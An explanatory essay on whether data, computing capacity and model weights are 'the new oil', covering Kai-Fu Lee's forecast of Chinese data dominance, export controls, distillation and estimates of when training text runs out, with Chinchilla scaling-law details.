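# The oil analogy in forecasts of AI power: data, computing capacity and model weights

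## What the comparison with oil claims

The oil analogy is the idea that some ingredient of artificial intelligence (AI) now has the place in the world economy that petroleum had in the twentieth century. People first applied it to data, later to the specialised chips that run AI, and occasionally to finished AI models. Many forecasts about who will hold power through AI rest on this analogy. Oil made some of its owners very rich, a group of exporting states pushed up the world price in the 1970s, and governments have used oil embargoes against each other. If data, chips or models resemble oil in the ways that matter, similar things should happen with them, and it is possible to check whether they have.

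### From data to an AI service

Modern AI models learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To make one, a company needs data (text, images, audio and computer code, much of it from the internet) and compute, or processing capacity. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of those.

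The model learns during training. The chips pass the data through a network of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. When the network gets an example wrong, perhaps by giving a low probability to the word that comes next in a sentence, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. They form a very large file, and anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model.

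According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, the first and largest part of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model on narrower material, such as examples of good answers, human ratings, or maths and coding tasks that a program can mark. For this they increasingly rely on synthetic data, which a model or program generates, so it doesn't have to be collected from people.

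Inference means running a trained model to answer a request or do a task. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, software splits the request into tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Chips then combine those tokens with the model's weights to produce the reply one token at a time. A 750-word itinerary is about 1,000 tokens, and companies that sell access to their models usually charge per million tokens. Newer models often work through many intermediate steps before they answer, so a hard question can take far more chip time than generating the reply alone.

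Training uses data and compute to produce weights, and inference uses weights and compute to produce answers. Both steps use up chip time, but not the data or the weights.

Some companies keep the finished file on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the open-closed gap is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can reproduce part of a model's ability without its file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself push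 the frontier forward, but it does help abilities to spread.

### How the phrase moved from data to chips

The British mathematician Clive Humby is usually credited with the phrase "data is the new oil". ICO's *Data as a commodity*, a page from the UK's data protection regulator, says it was the title of a speech he gave to a conference of the Association of National Advertisers in 2006. The University of Sheffield's *Clive Humby*, a profile of him as a visiting professor, describes an analogy with refining, in which data is distilled and built into by-products until businesses can use it. Michael Palmer of the same advertisers' association explained that crude has to become petrol, plastic or chemicals before it earns anything, and that data has to be analysed. In this form, the comparison is advice to marketers that raw data is worth little until somebody works on it, and it contains no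 forecast about who will hold power.

Claims about monopoly came later. The Economist's leading article *The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* (May 2017) compared Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft with Standard Oil, the trust that American authorities broke up in the early twentieth century. The five had made over $25 billion in net profit in a single quarter. The newspaper did not want to break them up, because it thought their size had benefited consumers and newcomers could still enter the market. The phrase spread faster after that article, according to JPT's *Data Is Not the New Oil*, a sceptical piece in a petroleum engineers' magazine. People soon applied the comparison to countries too, most famously the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who forecast that China would be the "Saudi Arabia of data".

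The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, objected early to the comparison. In *Sorry, Data Is Not the New Oil* (2018), it pointed out that any number of firms can use the same data, whereas a barrel of oil used by one party is unavailable to everyone else. In a later ITIF article, *Data Isn’t the New Oil; That Might Be a Good Thing*, David Moschella allowed that the similarities were strong, including the Rockefeller-sized fortunes. But he thought "semiconductors are the new oil" might be more accurate, because a crisis over Taiwan could interrupt chip supplies much as embargoes had interrupted oil supplies. Even then, he preferred to compare chips with the space race, because chip companies have to keep inventing new products, while oil companies have sold much the same one for decades.

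As early as 1981, Jerry Sanders, the head of the chip maker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), called semiconductor technology "the crude oil of the '80's". Skornia (1984), in *A Case Study In Realizing The American Dream*, a history of AMD by its former general counsel, argued that anyone who cornered the supply of chips, as the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had cornered oil in the 1970s, would have great influence in world business. American law forbade American chip makers to form such a cartel, so the more likely candidates were the Japanese manufacturers, who had just taken 70% of the American market for one generation of memory chips. But Skornia also noted that before OPEC, refiners and distributors such as the Rockefellers had made much more from oil than the producers of crude. By the same reasoning, the profits from chips might go to the companies that built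 computers out of them. Much of the present argument about who earns from AI already appears in Skornia's book.

The comparison returned in the 2020s, now applied to AI. Colvin's *Fortune* article *Semiconductors are 'the new oil.' That has major implications for business* (2024) lists the parallels: daily life depends on the product, small producing countries become important to everyone (Taiwan and South Korea then made all of the most advanced logic chips), governments intervene heavily, and access shapes war plans. He also quotes the oil historian Daniel Yergin, who said in 2008 that mastery would come "as much from a computer chip as from a barrel of oil". In March 2025 the economists Campanella and Haigh (2025) called chips, together with the data they support, the oil of the future. By early 2026 the comparison was being used in diplomacy. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary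 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes the US State Department's Pax Silica Declaration on AI and supply chains, whose prologue compares the role of compute and the minerals that go into it in this century to that of steel and oil in the last. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar, whose economies depend on oil and gas, have signed the declaration.

### The case for compute as a strategic resource

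Calling something "the new oil" can mean only that it is useful, which is a weak claim. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, two scholars of international relations, tried to say what more it takes for a good to be strategic. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, multiply three factors:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the good's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the firm making the decision. Nationalization is the degree to which that cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals. Because the formula multiplies these three factors, a good that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry need machine guns, but machine guns are not strategic because most countries can easily build or buy them.

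Ding and Dafoe treat oil as the model case because the externality arises in three ways. First, entry to the industry is hard, which leaves a few large producers. Second, oil raises productivity across the whole economy and the armed forces, and no single firm captures that gain. Third, a foreign supplier can cut it off, and countries burn so much oil that they struggle to stockpile it. In 1941, the United States imposed an oil embargo on Japan, which got 80% of its oil from there. Ding and Dafoe find the same three features in chips.

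People who borrow Ding and Dafoe's comparison tend to leave out two qualifications. First, a good can stop being strategic. Uranium looked scarce in the 1940s until prospectors found it in many countries, and when the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, synthetic nitrogen kept its explosives factories running. Second, Ding and Dafoe thought that the most important thing about AI was its effect on productivity across the economy, and that supply cut-offs were getting a disproportionate share of attention. Most of the "new oil" forecasts are about cut-offs and control.

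Erich Grunewald makes the fullest recent argument for comparing compute to oil in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He says that compute, like oil, is useful, concentrated, controllable and scarce. The analyst Peter Wildeford ran the same text in his newsletter, credited entirely to Grunewald.

To show that compute is useful, Grunewald cites what AI companies spend on it. OpenAI was paying nearly ten times as much for compute as for salaries, and the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled almost every year since 2019. Spending has grown since then, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, put the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or about 2% of US national income. Compute is also concentrated. Grunewald puts the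 United States' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Nvidia had 80–95% of the market for AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of leading-edge logic chips, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Grunewald's evidence on control is that the Allies' command of oil hurt Germany and Japan in the Second World War, that production of the best AI chips is more concentrated than oil production ever was, and that the United States already restricts what China can buy. He concedes that some restricted goods still reach China.

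Scarcity is the property readers are most likely to doubt, since the world has far more computing power every year. He answers that demand has grown even faster, pointing out that a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much, after inflation, as it had five years before. Later evidence fits this. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that chip production had overtaken electricity as the tightest limit on new AI capacity. Renting an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2023, cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although such prices normally fall quickly.

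In late 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for roughly a tenth of the training cost, and some observers concluded that chips mattered less than people had thought. Grunewald replies that companies spend the savings from efficiency on bigger models and more users. He adds that if a chip shortage were good for a country because it forced engineers to be clever, countries would put tariffs on chip imports, but instead they compete to get chips.

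Wildeford's readers raised objections that the four properties do not settle. One noted that people make compute, whereas they have to find oil. Another recalled that telecoms companies laid vast amounts of optical fibre in the late 1990s, just before better equipment multiplied what each strand could carry, and much of it went unused for years. If geology does not limit the supply of chips, the length of the shortage depends on how quickly factories are built and how long demand holds. CNAS estimated that a new factory takes two to four years to build, and described manufacturers who held back because earlier booms had ended in gluts. The head of TSMC expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix, a memory-chip maker, thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. Either shortage would be far shorter than the age of oil. A third reader asked where the productivity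 gains were. The question is fair, because the argument infers the value of compute mainly from how badly companies want it.

In *Digital oil* (*International Affairs*, 2025), Alison Lawlor Russell and Kevin McGravey use the oil comparison differently, as a guide for policy, in answer to people who compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments built nuclear weapons, own all of them and do not sell them, whereas private companies develop chips and AI, as they did oil, and sell them for countless civilian uses while states compete for access and worry about supply lines. The oil comparison therefore leads Russell and McGravey towards policies suited to a traded good: rules to keep the market stable, international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips, and attention to the environmental damage from making chips. The comparison could be a good guide for policy even if nobody ever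 grows rich or powerful by holding a stock of compute.

### Four predictions

The forecasts go further than that, and checking them takes three terms from economics.

A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents others from using it. *Consumers should own their data*, an article on the economics website VoxEU, gives a barrel of oil and an hour of an accountant's time as examples. Data is nonrival because a thousand people can use the same file. Rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. If a well is worth running only when oil sells for at least $20 a barrel, and the price is $70, the owner collects $50 of rent on each barrel. A commodity is a good whose units are interchangeable, so sellers compete on price alone. A miller who needs a certain grade of wheat does not care which farm grew it, so a farmer who asks more than the going price sells nothing.

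With these, the comparison comes apart into four predictions.

**Scarcity gives owners power.** An opinion article for Fox News makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that power once came from steel, then oil, then data, and now comes from compute, and that whoever controls compute will shape the century. The claim holds only if those without the resource cannot make it, replace it or manage with much less.

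**Owners collect lasting rents.** The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts this claim. In *Datacenter Delusions*, he complains that analysts treat compute as an almost magical substance that makes its holders rich, and asks whether the United Arab Emirates, which arranged in 2025 to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, or anyone else can become an "AI oil state". Competition normally passes the gains from a product to its buyers, and Ding and Dafoe expect rents only where something keeps competitors out, such as huge upfront costs or a long head start.

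**Sellers can form cartels.** A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit output or fix prices. An opinion article on illuminem, a website for sustainability commentary, warns of a "digital OPEC" that could ration AI compute and freeze whole economies. The article is speculative and does not explain how the members would enforce their agreement, which has always been the hard part for cartels.

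**Exporters gain leverage.** Exporter leverage is the power to change another state's conduct by withholding supply or attaching conditions to it. The model is the 1973 embargo, when Arab producers stopped selling oil to countries that supported Israel. Geo News' *Compute is the new oil*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that the same logic runs from that embargo through China's cut in rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 to the American chip controls of October 2022. The CSIS commentary is more cautious, arguing that oil can be captured at a single place, the well, while compute depends on several chokepoints (chips, software, energy and data centres), so a supplier can do some damage at each of them but cannot impose an equivalent of the 1973 embargo.

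People who call compute the new oil can make opposite predictions about it. Felix Salmon, for example, wants compute to become more like oil. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025), he proposes making it a tradable commodity, because oil futures once drew in waves of investment. But if compute were a true commodity with many sellers, no owner would have much power and rents would be thin, unless the sellers formed a cartel.

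### Where the likeness is close and where it is not

The predictions depend on physical and economic properties that differ a good deal between the four goods.

| | Oil | Data | Compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it rival? | Yes: a burned barrel is gone | No: many firms can train on the same text | Yes: two firms cannot use the same chip-hour | No, though every running copy needs chips |
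| Can owners store it? | Yes, but large reserves are hard to build | Yes, cheaply | Chips yes; chip time no, because an idle hour is lost | Yes, as a file |
| Does it lose value? | Hardly, though its price swings | Some does: old shopping records go stale, old novels much less | Usually, as faster chips arrive; a shortage can delay this | Yes, as better models appear |
| Can others copy it? | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No: they must buy or build chips | Yes, with the file; distillation copies part of the ability without it |
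| Can people make more? | Rarely: synthetic fuel exists but is costly | Yes: people produce it constantly, and programs generate synthetic data | Yes, but new factories take years | Yes, with data, compute and skill |

Compute comes closest to oil, because it can't be copied and capacity used by one buyer is unavailable to others. In March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules stalled sales of one Nvidia chip to China, the company moved the factory capacity to a newer chip that American firms had ordered. The main difference is that chips remain usable after the supply is cut off. An importer that loses its oil supply burns through its reserves and then stops, while one that loses its chip supply keeps the chips it has and falls behind gradually as they age and its rivals buy better ones.

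Data and weights are harder to fit to the oil analogy. Their owners can still keep others out through secrecy or law, and sometimes have good reason to. Jones and Tonetti (2020) show in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that firms may hoard data for fear that a competitor would use it to displace them, even where society would gain from wide use. But here the owners are restricting access to something that isn't scarce, and a forecast that relies on this restriction has to explain why it would last when a copy costs almost nothing.

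Eight cases test the predictions. Lee's forecast about China and the forecast that AI developers would run out of text both concern scarcity of data. The cartel prediction depends on whether chip companies can behave like OPEC. The market for rented GPUs, with the plan for compute futures (contracts to buy or sell chip time at a fixed price later), tests whether compute is becoming a commodity and how that affects its owners' rents. The American export controls are the main test of exporter leverage. The spread of open-weight models also bears on that leverage, since a country without the best chips may still be able to download a good model. The price of running models shows who collects rents now. The "intelligence curse" applies the rents prediction to politics by extending to AI the resource curse, the claim that income from natural resources tends to weaken growth, institutions or accountability.

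Oil income has lasted for decades, so the comparison holds only if AI gives someone a durable advantage, meaning a lead in ability, income or influence that lasts after rivals have had time to respond. A price spike or a few months' head start would not make anyone comparable to Saudi Arabia.

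## The forecast that China would be the "Saudi Arabia of data"

Kai-Fu Lee made this forecast in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), writing that in an age when data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". Lee is a Taiwanese-born computer scientist who set up Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, ran Google's business in China and then became a venture capitalist there. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, US senators read advance copies of the book, and conference organisers and journalists came to treat Lee as an oracle on Chinese AI.

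### Lee's figures and timetable

In December 2017, Lee and the analyst Paul Triolo published a white paper on Chinese AI with Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. According to Axios' news summary, *New paper*, Chinese people paid by phone 50 times as much as Americans, used their phones to order food 10 times as much, and used shared bicycles 300 times as much. Lee went on repeating these figures. All of this activity left records, and Lee and Triolo called China's data advantage "insurmountable by other countries". They wrote that a very good scientist with a ton of data would beat a super scientist with a small amount.

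The payments figure overstates China's advantage in data, because many Americans who don't pay by phone pay by card, and cards leave records too. In The China Project's *‘Go into a field with human-to-human interaction’*, Lee estimated that Tencent and Alibaba, the two Chinese giants of mobile payment, had easily 100 times as much data as PayPal, but probably only 10 times as much as Visa or Mastercard.

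Lee's case for data depended on his belief that the "Age of Discovery" in AI research was over, according to Chandler (2018) in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*. In his view, researchers had already found deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, and the remaining work was to apply it. Competent engineers could do that, so the advantage would pass to whoever had the most data. Lee (2018), in *The Four Waves of A.I.*, described how consumer apps collect this data in a form ready for training, since users label an example without being asked each time they choose whether to buy or click.

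Lee gave several dates for when China would catch up with or overtake the United States. Gao and Wu (2018), in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*, reported a September 2018 speech in which he expected China to be level with the United States in five years and able to leapfrog it eventually. Chandler understood from the book that China would overtake the United States within a decade. The shortest timetable is in NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, where Lee thought China could eclipse American business AI in as few as two years. The white paper also included forecasts that Tencent would lead Facebook, Alibaba would hold its own against Amazon, and Baidu, the Chinese search engine, would continue to lag Google.

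Lee qualified the claim. He told McKinsey that most Chinese business data was not yet fully digitised or structured, and that the United States would probably lead in business AI for five years or longer, which is hard to reconcile with the two-year forecast. In CBS News' *China's greatest natural resource may be its data*, he conceded that the total data passing through Chinese telecoms servers was "both too large and too raw" to be useful for AI. The forecast also depended on AI research staying roughly where it was. According to Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?*, Lee said it would be hard for the United States to keep its lead "without big breakthroughs".

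### Objections in 2019 and 2020

Matt Sheehan made the most detailed early reply in *Much Ado About Data* (2019), written for MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. He compared data with labour, where workers' skills and mobility matter to an economy as much as their number. He divided data into five dimensions and judged China and the United States on each.

| Dimension | Meaning | Ahead in 2019 | Sheehan's reasons |
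|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users a company draws data from | Neither | WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had 1.1 billion users, nearly all in China; Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide |
| Depth | How many sides of a user's life the data covers | China | Phones recorded bicycle trips, meals and appointments as well as online activity |
| Quality | Accuracy, and storage in a consistent digital form | United States | Its records were more reliable, and its hospitals and companies had digitised earlier |
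| Diversity | The range of people and languages | United States | Google and Facebook had users all over the world |
| Access | How easily firms and governments get data from public spaces | China | City governments shared camera data with private firms |

Sheehan called these judgements relatively subjective, but they showed that "more data" had no single meaning. He also raised the possibility that AI would come to need much less user data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and if such methods spread, user data would become less valuable, and advanced chips and research talent more so. He was right about chips and talent, although the change began with training on public text rather than self-play.

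Lee had also argued that Chinese users cared less about privacy, which made their data easier to collect. Jeffrey Ding told Fortune (2019) that this confused privacy from the government with privacy from companies, and that Chinese consumers were wary of firms that handled their data carelessly. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America warned in the South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* that the belief in a Chinese data advantage was helping opponents of American privacy law.

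*Messier than Oil* (2020), a paper on military AI from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argued that a country's total raw data is a poor measure of its advantage. In the paper's view, the advantage goes to the country that first reaches the "experimentation phase", with data for a particular application stored, cleaned, labelled and ready to train on. The paper also argued that commercial data was unlikely to help China much in building weapons, since military systems need data from the environment in which they will operate; even a million hours of city traffic footage, for example, would not teach a vehicle to recognise a shelled road. Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, said that data is not "a general-purpose resource". Jack Shanahan, the general who first ran the Pentagon's AI centre, preferred to compare data with mineral ore, according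 to War on the Rocks.

### Why payment records taught language models little

A food-delivery app is a good example of what Lee had in mind. The app shows a user twenty restaurants, the user picks one, and the company has an example of what it wants to predict. A model trained on millions of these choices gets good at predicting what people will order. Payment records can similarly be used to train models that detect fraud or decide whom to lend to.

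A language model has a different task, predicting the next token in a text. Payment records consist mostly of an amount, a time, a buyer and a merchant. A model trained on a trillion of them would learn how payments tend to follow one another, but almost nothing about grammar, chemistry or how to fix a computer program. Having 50 times as many records wouldn't help, because they don't contain that knowledge.

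Language models also removed the advantage of having users who label data as they browse. In ordinary text the next word is already the label, so a model can train on any sentence from the internet without anyone labeling it. Lee's condition excluded this breakthrough. In the 2018 essay, he wrote that AI worked only in clearly defined single domains and that there were no known engineering paths to more general abilities. Google researchers had published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, six months before his white paper.

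The comparison with Saudi Arabia had another weakness. The Saudi state controls its oil through one company, while China's consumer data was scattered among Tencent, Alibaba and many others, each with reasons to keep its own. Lee told CBS he did not think anyone in the government was mining it. By contrast, labs in Beijing and San Francisco can use the same public text from the web.

### The American lead

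*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model that made many researchers take language models seriously. About 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can download. Another 22% came from web pages that people had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes. The linked pages were the closest thing to Lee's consumer data, because they were chosen using approval from Reddit users. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) explains this for the original version of that collection. Common Crawl also supplied most of the training data for Meta's LLaMA and for BLOOM, an open multilingual model.

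GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, seems to have been trained on very little Chinese text. OpenAI did not publish its training data, but it did publish the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokeniser builds its vocabulary by joining the most frequent pairs of characters first, so the order of the vocabulary shows what was common in the text it was built from. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate that 62.6% of that text was computer code and only 3.2% was in any language other than English. OpenAI probably trained the model itself on a similar mix, but this is not certain.

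Lee's five-year deadline passed in September 2023. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and no Chinese model matched GPT-4. James Lewis of CSIS told The Wire China a story, which he called apocryphal, in which a senior Chinese official phoned Lee to ask, "How come the Americans came up with Chat-GPT?" The magazine also quoted Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, who called the prediction of Chinese leadership "premature". That is about right, since Lee's longest deadline, ten years, doesn't expire until 2028.

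### How Chinese firms came close

Lee founded a company, 01.AI, in March 2023 to build language models in Beijing, and its first major technical report, *Yi* (2024), is a good test of his theory. The report credits the models' performance primarily to data, but that data was 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and the web portion started from Common Crawl, a public archive. The engineers preferred 3 trillion well-filtered tokens to 10 trillion poorly filtered ones. Chinese web pages were harder to filter because a higher share contained pornography and gambling. For the later stage of training, the engineers wrote and checked fewer than 10,000 examples by hand. In preliminary tests, training on a small handmade set gave better results than training on public collections of several hundred thousand examples. The best Yi model roughly matched GPT-3.5, which was by then a generation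 old.

Some Chinese developers did have private data from social media. The makers of the Chinese model YAYI 2 mixed it with web documents and public datasets. *YAYI 2* (2023) reports that 10.6 of the 240 terabytes of raw material, about 4%, were left after cleaning.

Chinese firms have since closed most of the gap with American firms. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Developers tend to choose benchmarks that favour their own models, but few people in 2023 would have expected results like these.

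Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a lab can stay close to rivals with ten times its compute, which is roughly the position of the Chinese labs under American chip controls. The lab can improve its algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or train on the outputs of their models, which is called distillation. The essay gives most weight to distillation, which can plausibly cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation also takes little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025, while its close relative DeepSeek-V3 took 14.8 trillion tokens to train, mainly in English and Chinese, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). DW reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese labs of distilling their models.

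That explanation does not mention consumer records, but the omission proves little by itself because Epoch AI was not testing Lee's theory. Stronger evidence comes from which Chinese firms did well. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai among the top labs. Only Alibaba has a shopping and payments business of the kind Lee had in mind. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. The list omits Tencent, which owns WeChat, but it is partial and also omits ByteDance, which owns TikTok and has a serious AI lab. Still, if payment and delivery records were what mattered, start-ups without any should not have got this far.

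Some evidence suggests that Chinese labs are short of the data that matters now. The newsletter writer aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, passes on accounts of labs that distil an American model and then buy a narrower labelled dataset for $1–2 million, hoping to get 80–90% of the ability for a tenth to a fifth of the money. The accounts are hearsay, but they fit the argument in Gradient Flow, another newsletter, that Chinese models are limited because labs rely on distillation instead of investing in data pipelines, and that the American lead in coding agents is large and not closing. The labelled data these labs need is expensive because skilled people have to produce it, and China's 1.4 billion shoppers don't generate it as a by-product.

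### Where private data does give an advantage

Lee was right about a narrower point, that private data is valuable when the owner's own activity produces the examples a model needs and nobody else can collect them. For example, a video app's record of what people watched to the end is the data needed to predict what they will watch next. Language models benefit too. Luong reports that leading American labs add proprietary datasets, including search results and social media feeds, to data from the public web, and treat the composition of their training data as a trade secret. Most companies that own large search engines and social networks are American, so this advantage has so far tended to favor the United States, contrary to Lee's forecast.

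Armed forces have another kind of data. In May 2026, Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee for the Pentagon's AI office that the department had "operational data at scale" that no private actor could replicate, along with the chance to test systems in live conditions. He had a reason to promote what his department offers its suppliers, but his claim agrees with CSET's finding that military systems need military data, and companies can't get that data by scraping the web.

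The claim that China has a data advantage is now more about data from machines than data from shoppers. *The Weakest Link*, from the American advocacy group ARI, still counts data among China's strengths. In Luong's account, cheap open-weight models spread through Chinese factories, warehouses and robots, and their use generates records of physical work that improve the next models. The Chinese government encourages this by letting companies enter data as an asset on their balance sheets, and American limits on chip sales do little to stop it. This argument is stronger than the one about payments, because robots need examples of physical work, which are much scarcer on the internet than text.

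The advantage from factory data is still mostly a forecast. Luong writes that such data "may compound" into an advantage, and her comparison of 2025 models puts the United States ahead in large, high-quality training data, with China rapidly closing the gap. The largest training set she lists belongs to Nvidia, whose Cosmos model learned about the physical world from 9,000 trillion tokens, mostly visual, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Video and text tokens are not comparable, so the ratio means little, but Cosmos does show that an American company can gather data about the physical world without China's factories. Much depends on whether what a robot learns on one production line carries over to others. If it does, the country with the most factories could have data that resembles an oil field more than payment records ever did. If each line needs its own data, Chinese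 manufacturers will have many small advantages, each useful mainly to the firm that owns it.

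## The forecast that AI would run out of text

Lee's forecast was about which country had more data. A later forecast, that data will run short for everyone, resembles an old argument about oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, when drillers would have extracted about half of the oil in the ground. Production did peak in 1970, but shale drilling later opened up deposits that Hubbert had not counted, and in 2018 production passed the 1970 record.

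Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this forecast its best-known wording at a research conference in December 2024. He called data "the fossil fuel of AI", according to CEOInterviews' transcript, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, so pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, "will unquestionably end".

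Because text is nonrival, training doesn't use it up. Running out of text means that the largest possible training set stops growing while the supply of chips keeps growing. Every developer who can download the web reaches that limit at about the same amount of text. If the forecast is right, progress slows for everybody, and the owners of good text that nobody else has are best placed to collect rents.

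### How much text there is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published the first careful estimate. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues reworked the estimate in the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They start from Google's search index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimate that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens of text. They made similar estimates for other stocks of data, converting images and video into the equivalent amount of text.

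| Stock | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, the public web archive | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and messages | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | not estimated |
| Video | 1,350 | not estimated |

Much of the web is junk, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. But a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes, which can have the same effect as training on up to about five times as much text. Epoch AI's summary puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

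The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single training run would need the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% chance that the date falls between 2026 and 2032. The date comes earlier if developers "overtrain", which means giving a small model extra text so that it is cheaper to run. With five times the usual ratio of text to model size, the year is 2027, and with 100 times it is 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, a member of the group, told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck here".

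According to Epoch AI, the revision moved the date when high-quality text would run out from 2024 to 2028, for two reasons. The first paper assumed that half of all good text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than those sources, which multiplied the stock by five. The discovery about repeated passes multiplied it by another two to five. Hubbert's estimate went wrong in much the same way, because the size of a reserve depends on what people know how to use.

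The stock of text is much smaller in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), although Lee had compared China to Saudi Arabia for its data. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find substitutes for human-written text, above all synthetic data, and did not predict that progress would stop. They ruled out paying people to write more, calculating that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

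### What more text buys

Developers judge pretraining by a measure called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, its score for that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. A probability of 0.1 gives a score of about 2.3. The loss is the average of these scores over many tokens, and lower is better.

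In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. They put b at about 0.28, so each doubling of D cuts the last term, the penalty for having too little data, by about 18% (2^−0.28 ≈ 0.82). The formula also implies that as the budget of chip time grows, model size and training text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per weight. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the researchers trained at this ratio.

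The constants in the 2022 paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected b is 0.366, so doubling the text cuts the data term by about 22%. The original constants also implied about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted the 2022 group's other results, while the corrected ones give about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes in the 2022 paper can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15%, and that the rule of 20 holds under all three.

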